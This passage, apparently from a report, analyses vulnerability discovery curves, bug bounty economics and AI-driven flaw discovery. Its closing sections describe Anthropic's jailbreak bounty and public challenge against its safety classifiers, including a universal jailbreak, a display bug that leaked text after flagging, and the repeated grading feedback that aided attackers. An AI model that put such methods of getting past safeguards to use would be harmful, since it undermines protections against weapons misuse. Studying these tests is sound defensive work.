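Researchers had often pooled all versions of a browser or web server and drawn one vulnerability discovery curve for the product. Nguyen and Massacci object that each Firefox version may differ from the one before in 30 per cent or more of its code, so after a few versions the curve no longer describes the same program. Pooling can also create a trend that no single version shows, as it did when they combined Firefox 1.0 and 1.5.

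Keeping the versions separate leaves another problem, because they share code and the flaws in it. Nguyen traced the flaws in six Firefox versions, from 1.0 to 3.6. On average, 51 per cent of a version's flaws dated back to version 1.0, and another 17 per cent came from other earlier versions. About 40 per cent of the flaws were found after Mozilla had stopped supporting the version concerned. Firefox 1.0 has 378 flaws in his data, only 150 of which had been found when support ended.

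These shares are probably too high. Nguyen relied on the database's lists of affected versions, and when he later checked such lists against the code of Chrome and Firefox, he found that they systematically overstated the number of flaws in old versions. Nguyen and Massacci think these errors matter mainly for fits beyond month 24 or 36. Even so, shared code plausibly explains why, as *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* describes, the total for a long-lived browser can flatten and then start rising steadily again, much as it did for Windows 98.

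Some later models try to account for code shared between versions. Kim's model, an extension of the logistic curve, splits a version's flaws into those it shares with earlier versions and those it shares with later ones. It gives each group its own logistic curve and adds the curves together, weighted by the proportion of shared code. Kim and his colleagues tested it on two versions of the Apache web server and two of the MySQL database. Both this model and the plain logistic curve fitted with P-values of 0.99 or more, so the test could not show that the extra detail helped. Nguyen left the model out of the browser comparison because he could measure shared code only for Chrome and Firefox.

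Singh and colleagues went further and let the influence of one version on another change over time. In their model, the total for Windows XP is XP's own logistic growth plus α(t) times the number of flaws found in its successor, Vista. The multiplier is

α(t) = λ·e^(−γ(t − t₁))

where t₁ is Vista's launch, λ is the strength of the influence at that point and γ is the speed at which it fades. A matching term carries XP's flaws over to Vista. They define α as the proportion of flaws found in one version that are also present in the other, so it should never exceed 1.

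The fitted value of λ for XP is 4.66, which would mean that each flaw found in Vista revealed more than four in XP. For 2012, the model attributes about 66 XP flaws to discoveries in Vista, but Singh and colleagues' own data list only 31 XP flaws for that year. The model follows the historical totals closely, but they fitted its ten constants to just 17 yearly figures for XP and 12 for Vista. With so little data, a model can fit closely even if its constants have impossible values.

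They also tried the older kind of multi-release model, in which the influence stays constant, but could not get stable estimates from the same data. They could not test their own model's forecasts either, because the estimates became too unstable to use when they fitted it only to the years up to 2012. They suggested repeating the work on modern browsers, Android or the Linux kernel, which have fuller records.

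## Whether finding flaws uses them up

A discovery curve can flatten because few flaws remain or because few people are looking for them. The cause matters for a forecast because new searchers will find little if few flaws remain, but may find more if the product was neglected.

### Four operating systems without a clear decline

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether finding and fixing flaws improves software enough to justify the work. If it does, the discovery rate for a given release should fall as the release ages. He took his dates from ICAT, the forerunner of the National Vulnerability Database, as of May 2003. He chose four releases with few flaws in common, counted the new flaws in each quarter of a release's life, and fitted a straight line and an exponential decline to the counts.

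| System | Released | Flaws | P-value, straight line | P-value, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | 0.589 | fit failed |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | 0.171 | 0.174 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | 0.167 | 0.292 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | 0.172 | 0.325 |

Unlike the earlier P-values, these give the chance of a trend at least this strong if the true rate were constant, so a small value would be evidence of a decline. None is below 0.05, and the line for Windows NT slopes slightly upwards. Rescorla also ran a Laplace test, which checks whether discoveries cluster towards the beginning or the end of a record. It showed a significant decline only at the very end of each record, where he considered the data unreliable.

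Later papers often credit Rescorla with finding a decline in one of the four systems. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), a reply to Rescorla, names Red Hat 6.2, which is not one of the four. *Time Lag-Based Modelling for Software Vulnerability Exploitation Process* (Anand, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) says his models performed well on Red Hat 7.0, but his own results for that system are no more significant than those for Solaris.

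His tests could easily have missed a real decline, though. Red Hat 7.0 had been out for less than three years, and people had found an average of fewer than five flaws in it per quarter. The fitted line falls by about 0.6 flaws each quarter, which would be steep if real, but eleven noisy quarters are too few to establish a decline.

To use more of the data, Rescorla grouped 1,391 flaws from dozens of programs by the year each flaw first appeared in released software. Of the groups for 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a significant decline in the discovery rate. He then pooled all the flaws, knowing that this would exaggerate any decline because programs released during the study could not yet have old flaws. Even so, he estimated a half-life (the time in which people find half of the remaining flaws) of about two and a half years, though the constant he printed gives 2.8. The decline was slightly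 slower for high-severity flaws alone. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant discovery rate.

Oliver Friedrichs, a manager at the security company Symantec, objected on a security mailing list that Rescorla had no data on how closely people had examined each program. He thought the mail server sendmail might be a counterexample, but acknowledged that he was relying on experience rather than numbers.

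### OpenBSD over seven and a half years

Ozment and Schechter ran a cleaner test on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably would not either. Their data run from the release of version 2.3 in May 1998 to November 2005 and cover fifteen versions. ICAT often left old versions off its lists, which made flaws look younger than they were, so they went through the source code's history by hand to find when each flaw had entered the system.

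People reported 140 flaws in that time, and 87 of them (62 per cent) were already present in version 2.3. That share is roughly what we would expect from the age of the code, since at least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version had not changed since version 2.3.

Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. The Laplace test showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year. Only one of seven reliability formulas, Musa's logarithmic one, both fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably. Under that formula, the estimated rate fell from 0.051 flaws a day to 0.024.

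The decline was slow. Half of the original flaws that people reported took more than 2.6 years to find, and the median for all original flaws is at least that long, because some may still have been undiscovered. Ozment and Schechter also estimated that people had found 67.6 per cent of all the original flaws. This figure is doubtful because the logarithmic formula sets no upper limit on the number of flaws, so it is unclear what total the percentage refers to.

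New code also kept adding flaws to OpenBSD. During the first seven release periods, people found 55 original flaws and 18 introduced by later code. During the last eight, they found 32 original flaws and 35 newer ones. The total fell only from 73 to 67, so users would have noticed little change in the number of reports even though the original code was improving.

Rescorla may have seen no decline in FreeBSD and Red Hat because his records for each covered only about three years, while OpenBSD's decline took six years to become significant. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for his Windows NT and Solaris releases, which were nearly seven years old. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer code was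 not necessarily more secure.

### Why the easy flaws go first

Anderson's formula did badly on Windows and on browsers, but the argument behind it is still useful. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, consider a program that starts with N₀ flaws. Each random test has a probability εᵢ of exposing flaw i, and testers fix each flaw as soon as they find it. Flaw i survives t tests with probability e^(−εᵢt), so the expected discovery rate is

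E(t) = Σ εᵢ·e^(−εᵢt)

Every term in the sum shrinks as t grows, so the rate always falls. The current rate therefore cannot exceed the average rate so far, which is the number of flaws found, N(t), divided by t:

E(t) ≤ N(t)/t ≤ N₀/t

This is an upper limit. How close the rate comes to it depends on how widely the values of ε are spread. Suppose that the number of flaws per unit of ε is k/ε, where k is a constant. Each tenfold band then holds the same number of flaws, about 2.3k. There are as many flaws that take 100 to 1,000 tests to find as there are flaws that take 1,000 to 10,000. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

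E(t) ≈ ∫ ε·(k/ε)·e^(−εt) dε = k·∫ e^(−εt) dε = k/t

The ε in front cancels the ε in k/ε, and the remaining integral from zero to infinity is 1/t. This result holds when t is well above the time needed to find the easiest flaws and well below the time needed to find the hardest. It corresponds to α = 1 in the earlier formula for the discovery rate, R = K·n^(−α). The total number of flaws found grows as k·ln t, so each tenfold increase in testing finds about 2.3·k more flaws.

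Brady and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, starting from k/t and deducing the k/ε spread. They claim any large program will follow k/t, because other patterns would either break the upper limit or die away. This claim is the looser part of the argument, because it considers only departures that follow a power of t. They cite measurements from commercial software that show the k/ε spread among the harder faults and a steeper spread among the easier ones.

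For example, a program might have 20 easy flaws that each take an average of 100 hours of searching to find, and 20 hard flaws that each take an average of 10,000 hours.

| Hours of search | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Discovery rate per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 19.8 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 18.1 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 7.4 | 0.07 |

By hour 1,000 the discovery rate has fallen by a factor of about 110, yet 18 of the 40 flaws remain. If all flaws were equally easy to find, the rate would be proportional to the number left, and a drop this large would mean that fewer than one remained. The logistic formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find.

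With only two kinds of flaw, the rate falls in steps. Adding 20 flaws that take 1,000 hours each to find fills the gap between them. The rate is then 9.4 flaws per 100 hours at hour 100 and 0.92 at hour 1,000, so it falls to about a tenth after ten times as much searching, as k/t predicts.

Brady and colleagues also explain that a new tester often finds important bugs quickly in already tested software because testers concentrate on the areas they know. If a team spends all its tests on a tenth of a program, that tenth ends up as clean as if the team had run ten times as many tests across the whole program, but the rest is unchanged. The team's falling failure rate therefore gives almost no information about how the program will perform for a customer who uses it differently. Likewise, a red team could stop finding jailbreaks before a launch even though people who try other approaches would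 still find them.

### Fewer flaws or fewer searchers

The t in k/t counts tests. Rescorla and Ozment and Schechter counted months and days instead, because nobody had recorded how much searching took place. The meaning of the fall from 58 reports to 28 in OpenBSD therefore depends on how much people searched. If they spent half as many hours searching in the second half of the study, they found flaws at almost the same rate per hour, and the fall isn't evidence that flaws were running out. If they spent twice as many hours, each flaw had become about four times as hard to find.

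Yearly counts can also stay flat while flaws become harder to find. Suppose each test finds new flaws at a rate of k/t, where t is the total number of tests run so far, and t doubles every year. The running total of flaws found, k·ln t, then rises by k·ln 2 each year. Rescorla's flat counts are therefore compatible with depletion, and OpenBSD's counts could have fallen without it.

Both studies acknowledge this weakness. Rescorla noted that his only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also the quantity he wanted to explain. He was somewhat reassured that the total found across all software had been fairly steady from 1999 to 2003, but that total is little evidence of how much attention any one program received. Ozment and Schechter wrote that they would need to adjust for both effort and skill, and that vulnerability reports contain data on neither.

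The researchers' own data suggest that attention affects how many flaws are reported. Code added in version 2.4 had 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. That version introduced the OpenSSL encryption library and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Ozment and Schechter suspect that such security code drew extra scrutiny, although it may simply have had more flaws.

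Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns in the fixes to three open-source projects, including 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla. For Mozilla, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This doesn't show which caused which, since a project with more flaws to fix also needs more people to fix them.

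### Putting effort into the model

The remedy is to record effort and make it an input to the model. Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper, *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*. They could find no suitable data, so they attacked Juice Shop, a mock online store deliberately filled with flaws for training. They found 43 flaws in eight sessions of about five hours each. For each session, they recorded the time attributed to automated scanning, to intercepting and altering web traffic with a tool, and to manual inspection.

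Their model gives each session a baseline hazard, h, and adjusts it for the work done. The chance of finding a given flaw in a session, if nobody has found it yet, is

1 − (1 − h)^g, where g = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the times for the three activities, and the β constants measure how much each contributes. A session with more productive work has a larger g and a higher chance of finding each flaw. The model multiplies these chances by an estimated total number of flaws to get the expected number found.

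Sorrentino and colleagues tried eight versions of the model, each with a different formula for h, and compared them with the logistic curve. They also fitted the models to the first seven sessions and predicted the eighth.

| Model | Squared error, all sessions | Squared error, predicting session 8 | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, by session | 34.3 | 5.60 | 47.0 |
| Logistic, by recorded tool time | 21.6 | 1.78 | 41.9 |
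| Effort model, negative binomial hazard | 0.96 | 0.10 | 35.0 |
| Effort model, "S" hazard | 0.89 | 0.09 | 36.9 |

The best effort models were far more accurate, and they still scored better on AIC despite having more constants. Replacing sessions with recorded time also improved the logistic curve considerably.

But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The two winning versions have five and six constants, and in the forecasting test Sorrentino and colleagues fitted them to seven points and scored them on one. Five of the eight effort models predicted session 8 less accurately than the logistic curve based on recorded time.

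The measure of effort is also questionable. The recorded times add up to only 43 minutes of about 40 hours' work. For manual inspection, the testers timed themselves repeating the steps that led to each flaw. This leaves out unsuccessful searching and tends to give a larger figure for sessions with more finds, so the effort figure partly depends on the number of flaws it is used to predict. A real forecast would also have to estimate future effort, but here the testers already knew how long they had spent in session 8.

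### AI searchers in 2026

The effort put into finding software vulnerabilities changed abruptly in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find software flaws on its own, and gave trusted partners access to it. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks progress in AI, plots the number of new CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. The plot shows a jump that coincides with the announcement.

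According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026), the 21 organisations in Epoch AI's count reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for the pre-Mythos record from about 440 to about 490, because databases revise severity ratings after publication. That would make 1,500 about three times the record.

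These counts leave out flaws that people have found but not yet made public. Anthropic claims that Project Glasswing, its effort to check critical software with its models, has alone found more than 10,000 high-severity and critical flaws. The true rise in discoveries could therefore be much larger than the published one.

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, found that the number of CVEs of all severities was more than 46 per cent above its original forecast. FIRST now expects about 66,000 CVEs in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes most of the rise to AI tools, while APNIC also mentions changes in how organisations report flaws.

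Changes in reporting can badly distort vulnerability counts. The Linux project gained the right to issue CVE numbers in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes, which inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the 2026 rise, but that growing interest in looking for bugs may also explain part of it.

A discovery curve fitted to any of these products before April 2026 could not have predicted the jump, because elapsed time and the past count of flaws gave no sign of a new kind of searcher. In the example of 20 easy and 20 hard flaws, the discovery rate had fallen to 0.18 per 100 hours by hour 1,000. If a tool that found the hard flaws a hundred times faster arrived then, the rate would jump to about 18 per 100 hours, nearly as high as on the first day. After another 100 hours, the tool would have found about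 11 of the 18 remaining flaws, and the rate would be falling again. A surge in reports could therefore be followed by a real shortage of flaws or, if the tools keep improving, by more surges.

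## What software bug bounties show about effort and reward

Bug bounties provide some of the information about searchers that vulnerability databases lack, because a company that pays for flaws knows who reported each one, when, and how much it paid. If the company changes its payments, researchers can see what happens to the reports.

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes a list of the products it covers, rules for taking part and a table of payments. An outsider who finds a flaw sends a report with steps to reproduce it. Staff check whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether they already knew about it. Usually, only the first person to report a flaw gets the money. At Google, a panel sets the final amount, based partly on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how good the report is. Wang, Banchio and colleagues used Google's own records in *Incentives and Outcomes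 in Bug Bounties* (2025) and found that most reports to the company lead to no fix.

### The searcher's decision

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to search a product. Let p be the chance that the search turns up a valid flaw that nobody has reported yet, R the payment and c the value of the time spent. Then

expected gain = p·R − c

For example, a programme pays $5,000, and a researcher thinks 50 hours of work would have a 10 per cent chance of earning it. The expected reward is $500, or $10 an hour. A newly launched programme pays only $2,000, but few people have examined the product, so the same 50 hours would have a 40 per cent chance of success. The expected reward there is $800, or $16 an hour, so the researcher should switch. If the older programme doubled its payment to $10,000, its expected reward would rise to $1,000 and the researcher should stay. In practice the gain would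 be smaller, because a higher payment also attracts competitors, who reduce the researcher's chance of success.

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared the Chrome and Firefox programmes over three years. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, an average of about $1,160. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws, or $3,000 each. In both programmes, most recipients received only one reward, and searching for flaws typically paid less than a full-time job.

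Chrome attracted more than twice as many successful reports as Firefox, with a much lower average payment. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google paid small sums for most flaws and very large sums for a few. The researchers compared Google's approach to a lottery, in which people accept a lower expected return if the top prize is big enough, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013). A comparison of only two programmes cannot separate the effect of the prize structure from other differences between the browsers.

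The bounties were cheap for what they produced. According to Network Computing, each programme cost about as much as employing one member of a browser security team, which the researchers estimated at about $500 a day. But bounties accounted for only 28 per cent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. Company staff and others found the rest, so changing the bounty directly affects only about a quarter of a browser's discovery curve.

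### A burst at launch and a long tail

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied payments up to February 2016 from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. In most programmes, discoveries peaked within weeks of launch, and this burst produced the majority of them. After that, the typical rate fell in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. A typical programme ten times as old therefore received valid reports at about 40 per cent of the earlier rate, compared with 10 per cent under Anderson's k/t formula.

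A discovery rate that falls as t^(−0.4) gives a total that grows as t^0.6 and never levels off. If this formula held from the first day, the first four weeks would supply only about 14 per cent of the flaws found in two years. The formula therefore describes the later decline but not the early burst of reports, and a forecaster would need to model the launch period separately. Individual programmes also differed widely from the average. Twitter's received reports at a nearly constant rate, while reports to VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

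The rate falls partly because researchers have reason to leave. In any one programme, the number of researchers who reached a k-th paid flaw fell as k^(−1.85), while the total they had earned by then rose as k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k^(−0.45), so the payoff at the tenth flaw is about a third of that at the first. Across all programmes, the payoff rises slowly, as k^0.19, so a researcher does better by moving between programmes than by staying in one. These payoffs don't subtract the cost of researchers' time, because Maillart and colleagues had no data on it.

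They also estimated that for each extra programme that opened in a given month, each existing programme received about 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports that month. The oldest programmes lost the least, contrary to what they had expected. In the version of their model that best controls for differences between programmes, the loss shrinks as a programme ages and disappears after about 16 months. One possible reason is that the researchers most inclined to move had already left.

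New researchers keep discoveries coming in the later stages of a bug bounty programme. The number of flaws found in a programme grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers, so a programme with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues think this supports Brady and colleagues' argument that new testers find what others miss.

That result is surprisingly strong, since people searching the same product should often find the same flaws. Two features of the data probably inflate it. The data consists of payment records, so it seems to leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. Products with many easy flaws also presumably attract more researchers, which would produce the same pattern even if an extra researcher added little.

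### How reports respond to higher payments

In 2012, Google saw a significant drop in outside reports of bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. According to the Chromium Blog's *Chromium Vulnerability Rewards Program* (2012), the company took this as a sign that bugs were becoming harder to find. It added bonuses of $1,000 or more for flaws that were especially easy to exploit, were in stable parts of the code or affected many other products. The post gives no figures for how many people were searching, so the drop could also mean that some had gone elsewhere. Higher payments were a reasonable response to either cause.

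Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, here the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in payment. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the payment brings about 20 per cent more reports. Kiran Sridhar's Stanford thesis, *Hacking for Good*, estimated a median elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 from HackerOne data, which means higher payments brought in more reports, but not many more.

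Wang and colleagues had a better test, a change in what Google's main bounty paid. The amounts had been roughly the same since 2013. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum for the most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left payments for the least sensitive ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, counting each distinct flaw once. They also tracked two Google programmes whose payment tables stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's services and one for open-source software.

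| Flaws reported | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Flaws affecting the most sensitive products, which Google calls Tier 0, showed the biggest change. Their elasticity was 7.24, with a wide interval of 2.2 to 32.4. The published shares imply that researchers reported about six such flaws in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after it. The average wait between reports fell from about three months to nine days.

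The evidence that higher payments caused the rise in the total is weak. Wang and colleagues estimated a jump of 10 flaws a month at the moment of the change, but the interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more. The total did not rise when they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme that October. The evidence is stronger for the Tier 0 increase, which was statistically significant at the moment of the change, while the comparison programmes showed no significant rise in any category.

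People already in the programme did much of the extra searching for Tier 0 flaws. The share of reports about Google's ordinary products fell by half, which suggests that experienced researchers had switched to better-paid targets. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some researchers search for a living and go where the pay is highest, while others come across a flaw in ordinary use and report it if the payment is worth the effort.

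A forecast made in June 2024 would have been much further off for serious flaws than for flaws overall. At the earlier rate, Google could have expected about 212 flaws of all kinds in the following six months, and it received 290. It could have expected about two Tier 0 flaws and received about 20. A discovery curve for all flaws can therefore look almost normal while serious flaws arrive ten times as fast as expected.

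The higher rate may not have lasted. Tier 0 reports and reports of exceptional quality seemed to taper off in late 2025, which could mean that researchers had already found the flaws that the higher payments made worth looking for. But by then rival companies had also raised their payments and AI tools had become popular, so Wang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

### Price as a measure of security

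If a high price draws no reports, finding a flaw probably costs more than that price. Stuart Schechter and Andy Ozment, who later wrote the OpenBSD study, had each worked on ways to use this idea. As Maillart and colleagues summarise it, Ozment proposed an auction in which the payment starts at R₀ and rises steadily:

R(t) = R₀ + ε·t

Here ε is the amount added to the price in each unit of time, and only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. A researcher who has found a flaw can earn more by waiting, but risks losing the whole reward if someone else reports it first. Suppose the price starts at $1,000 and rises by $500 a week, and the first report arrives after 18 weeks, when the price is $10,000. If several people could have found the flaw for much less, one of them would probably have reported it sooner. The final price is therefore a rough estimate of the cost of finding the easiest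 remaining flaw.

Most bounties have fixed prices, which give only a lower limit on the cost of finding a flaw. Researchers respond to the expected reward, p·R, where p is their chance of earning the reward R. If a $50,000 bounty goes unclaimed for a year and researchers think they have a one-in-four chance of earning it, the offer is worth $12,500 to them, so the lack of claims shows only that a flaw costs more than $12,500 to find.

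A bounty's rules can further limit what its price shows about effort. A bounty that excludes part of a product provides no information about that part. An invitation-only programme offers its price to a small group, which may not include the person willing to search for the least money. Payments can also understate effort, because some people report flaws to programmes that pay nothing, for the sake of their reputation, and those flaws still took time to find.

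Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy flaws to resell them, tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties, though only for a select set of flaws. An unclaimed bounty may therefore mean that people found flaws and sold them elsewhere. Companies cannot simply outbid the brokers. HackerOne warns in *The Wolves of Vuln Street* that six-figure payments for single flaws could tempt developers and testers to stop working on their own software and hunt for flaws in it instead.

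Before July 2024, Google received Tier 0 reports about once every three months. When it raised the reward, it found that there were more such flaws to discover. The earlier rate was probably low because few of them were worth finding for the old reward. A company that pays for jailbreaks would need to be similarly cautious about treating an unclaimed reward as proof of a strong safeguard.

Even a well-run bounty is a poor guide to how many flaws remain, because the price reflects only the next one. HackerOne's modelling of the market for flaws suggests that bounties mostly remove the ones that are easy to find, according to eWeek's *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say*. In the model, paying people to build tools that find whole classes of flaws improved security more than bounties did.

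### Reports written with AI

AI tools let people write bug reports with very little effort, whether or not the flaw is real. Suppose a bounty pays $500 and a generated report has a 1 per cent chance of being valid. The expected reward is $5 for perhaps a minute's work, so it makes sense to send hundreds of them. The company's staff then have to check them.

This happened to curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, told Computer Weekly, in *Vulnerability reports* (2026), that more than 15 per cent of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5 per cent from 2025. The number of reports doubled that year, so every 100 earlier reports, at least 15 of them real, were replaced by 200 with fewer than 10 real ones. Confirmed flaws therefore fell by at least a third.

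Stenberg also said that each report now takes longer to check. Even at a constant two hours per report, for example, checking time per real flaw would have risen from about 13 hours to 40. He ended the bounty in January 2026. AI may not explain the whole decline, since he also suggested that researchers could have found the easy flaws in the programme's first five years.

Google reached a similar point with its open-source bounty, one of the two programmes Wang and colleagues used for comparison. In March, the company warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, including some about bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (ITPro, *This pause is due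 to a significant rise in automated submissions*, 2026). Intel has also suspended its bounty, but AI is only the suspected reason (Tom's Hardware, *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, 2026).

The same tools also find many real flaws. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 update, 167 in April and 966 in September, and that it started using Claude Mythos around April. AI has therefore made it easier for skilled teams to find real flaws and for everybody to submit false reports.

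The raw number of reports is therefore a poor measure of effort or discovery. Confirmed flaws are a better measure, but their dates now depend on how quickly overloaded staff can check them. The curve can also stop for reasons unrelated to the software. Google has promised an update on its open-source programme in the first quarter of 2027. Until the programme reopens, its count of newly reported product flaws will stay flat, however many flaws people find.

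## Anthropic's jailbreak bounty and public challenge

Anthropic estimated how many hours people spent looking for flaws in two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, safety classifiers that it trains on machine-written examples of allowed and forbidden content. Google's bounty records do not include such hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first test, an invited bounty in 2024, but one team found one in the second, a public challenge in February 2025.

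### The invited bounty of 2024

HackerOne ran the bounty programme, and Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. An automatic grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high.

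Over two months, the testers submitted 113 reports. Nine passed on more than six of the ten questions, and none passed on all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. A universal jailbreak has to work on the hard questions too, so a different set of ten could have changed the result.

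One report that at first seemed successful depended on a software error that let users see a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic treated this as a flaw in the deployment, not in the classifiers. That is reasonable for judging classifiers, but a forecast of when users will get dangerous answers should count both kinds of flaw, since attackers can exploit either.

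Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. Almost $3,000 of that went to testers who filled in surveys about their hours. The company used the surveys to calibrate its estimate of 4,720 hours, and it warns that relying on self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to clear the questions one after another. There was no prize until 5 February, when the company offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

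Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, so all the successes came between 8 and 10 February. Anthropic does not say which came on which day. It judged one jailbreak, from a team of two, to be universal, and another to be borderline because that jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two winners each used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

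| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Public challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Recorded attempts | 113 reports | More than 300,000 chats |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

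The participant counts are not quite comparable. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the 339 includes only people who got past the classifiers on the first question, so it leaves out an unknown number who tried and failed.

The defence had also changed. The 2024 classifiers refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built an updated version, trained to block chemical weapons questions, that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The challenge was also about chemical weapons, so it probably used this version or a similar one.

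When Anthropic applied the new method to the 2024 subject matter and replayed a sample of the testers' old prompts, fewer succeeded than against the original classifiers, which had stopped all but 0.5 per cent. But Anthropic pointed out that those testers had been attacking the old system. The lower success rate did not predict that people who could practise on a new version would break it within a week.

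Feedback also came much faster in the challenge. Testers in the 2024 bounty could usually revise a submission only once, after learning which answers had passed. In the challenge, participants could have their answers graded as often as they liked, and everyone who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

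### The two curves, and what one predicted for the other

A discovery curve for each test would plot universal jailbreaks found against total hours of searching. The 2024 curve stays at zero until it ends at about 4,720 hours. If participants spread their hours evenly over the week, the 2025 curve stays at zero for about 2,600 hours, rises to one during the next 1,100 and stops when the challenge ends. A curve counting everyone who cleared all eight questions, by any means, reaches four over those 1,100 hours. It is steepest at the end, so it shows no sign of saturation.

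The logistic curve cannot make a forecast from a record with no finds. A simpler method is to assume a constant hazard and treat every possible value of it as equally likely beforehand. After T hours of searching with no find, the chance of at least one find in the next t hours is then

t / (T + t)

With T at 4,720 hours and t at 3,700 hours, the formula gives a 44 per cent chance. With calendar time instead, using the 60 days before the challenge and the seven days of the challenge, it gives about 10 per cent. The two figures differ only because the challenge packed so many hours into one week. A single success cannot show that 44 per cent was the right figure, but anyone relying on calendar time would have been far too confident.

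The system and the searchers both changed, though both forecasts assume they stay the same. The forecasts also assume that everyone's hours are equally productive. Anthropic estimates that the four winners each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The average participant spent about 11. The winners' 200 hours were therefore only about 5 per cent of the total, and most of the other hours came from people who stopped well short of the time any winner took.

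This probably explains part of the flat start. Someone who needs 33 hours must work more than six and a half hours a day to finish within five days. A model that assumes a constant hazard from the first hour will therefore predict finds too early in a short, intense test. The number of people willing to spend a full working week on the problem may predict finds better than total hours, but Anthropic has published only the total.

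### Successor classifiers

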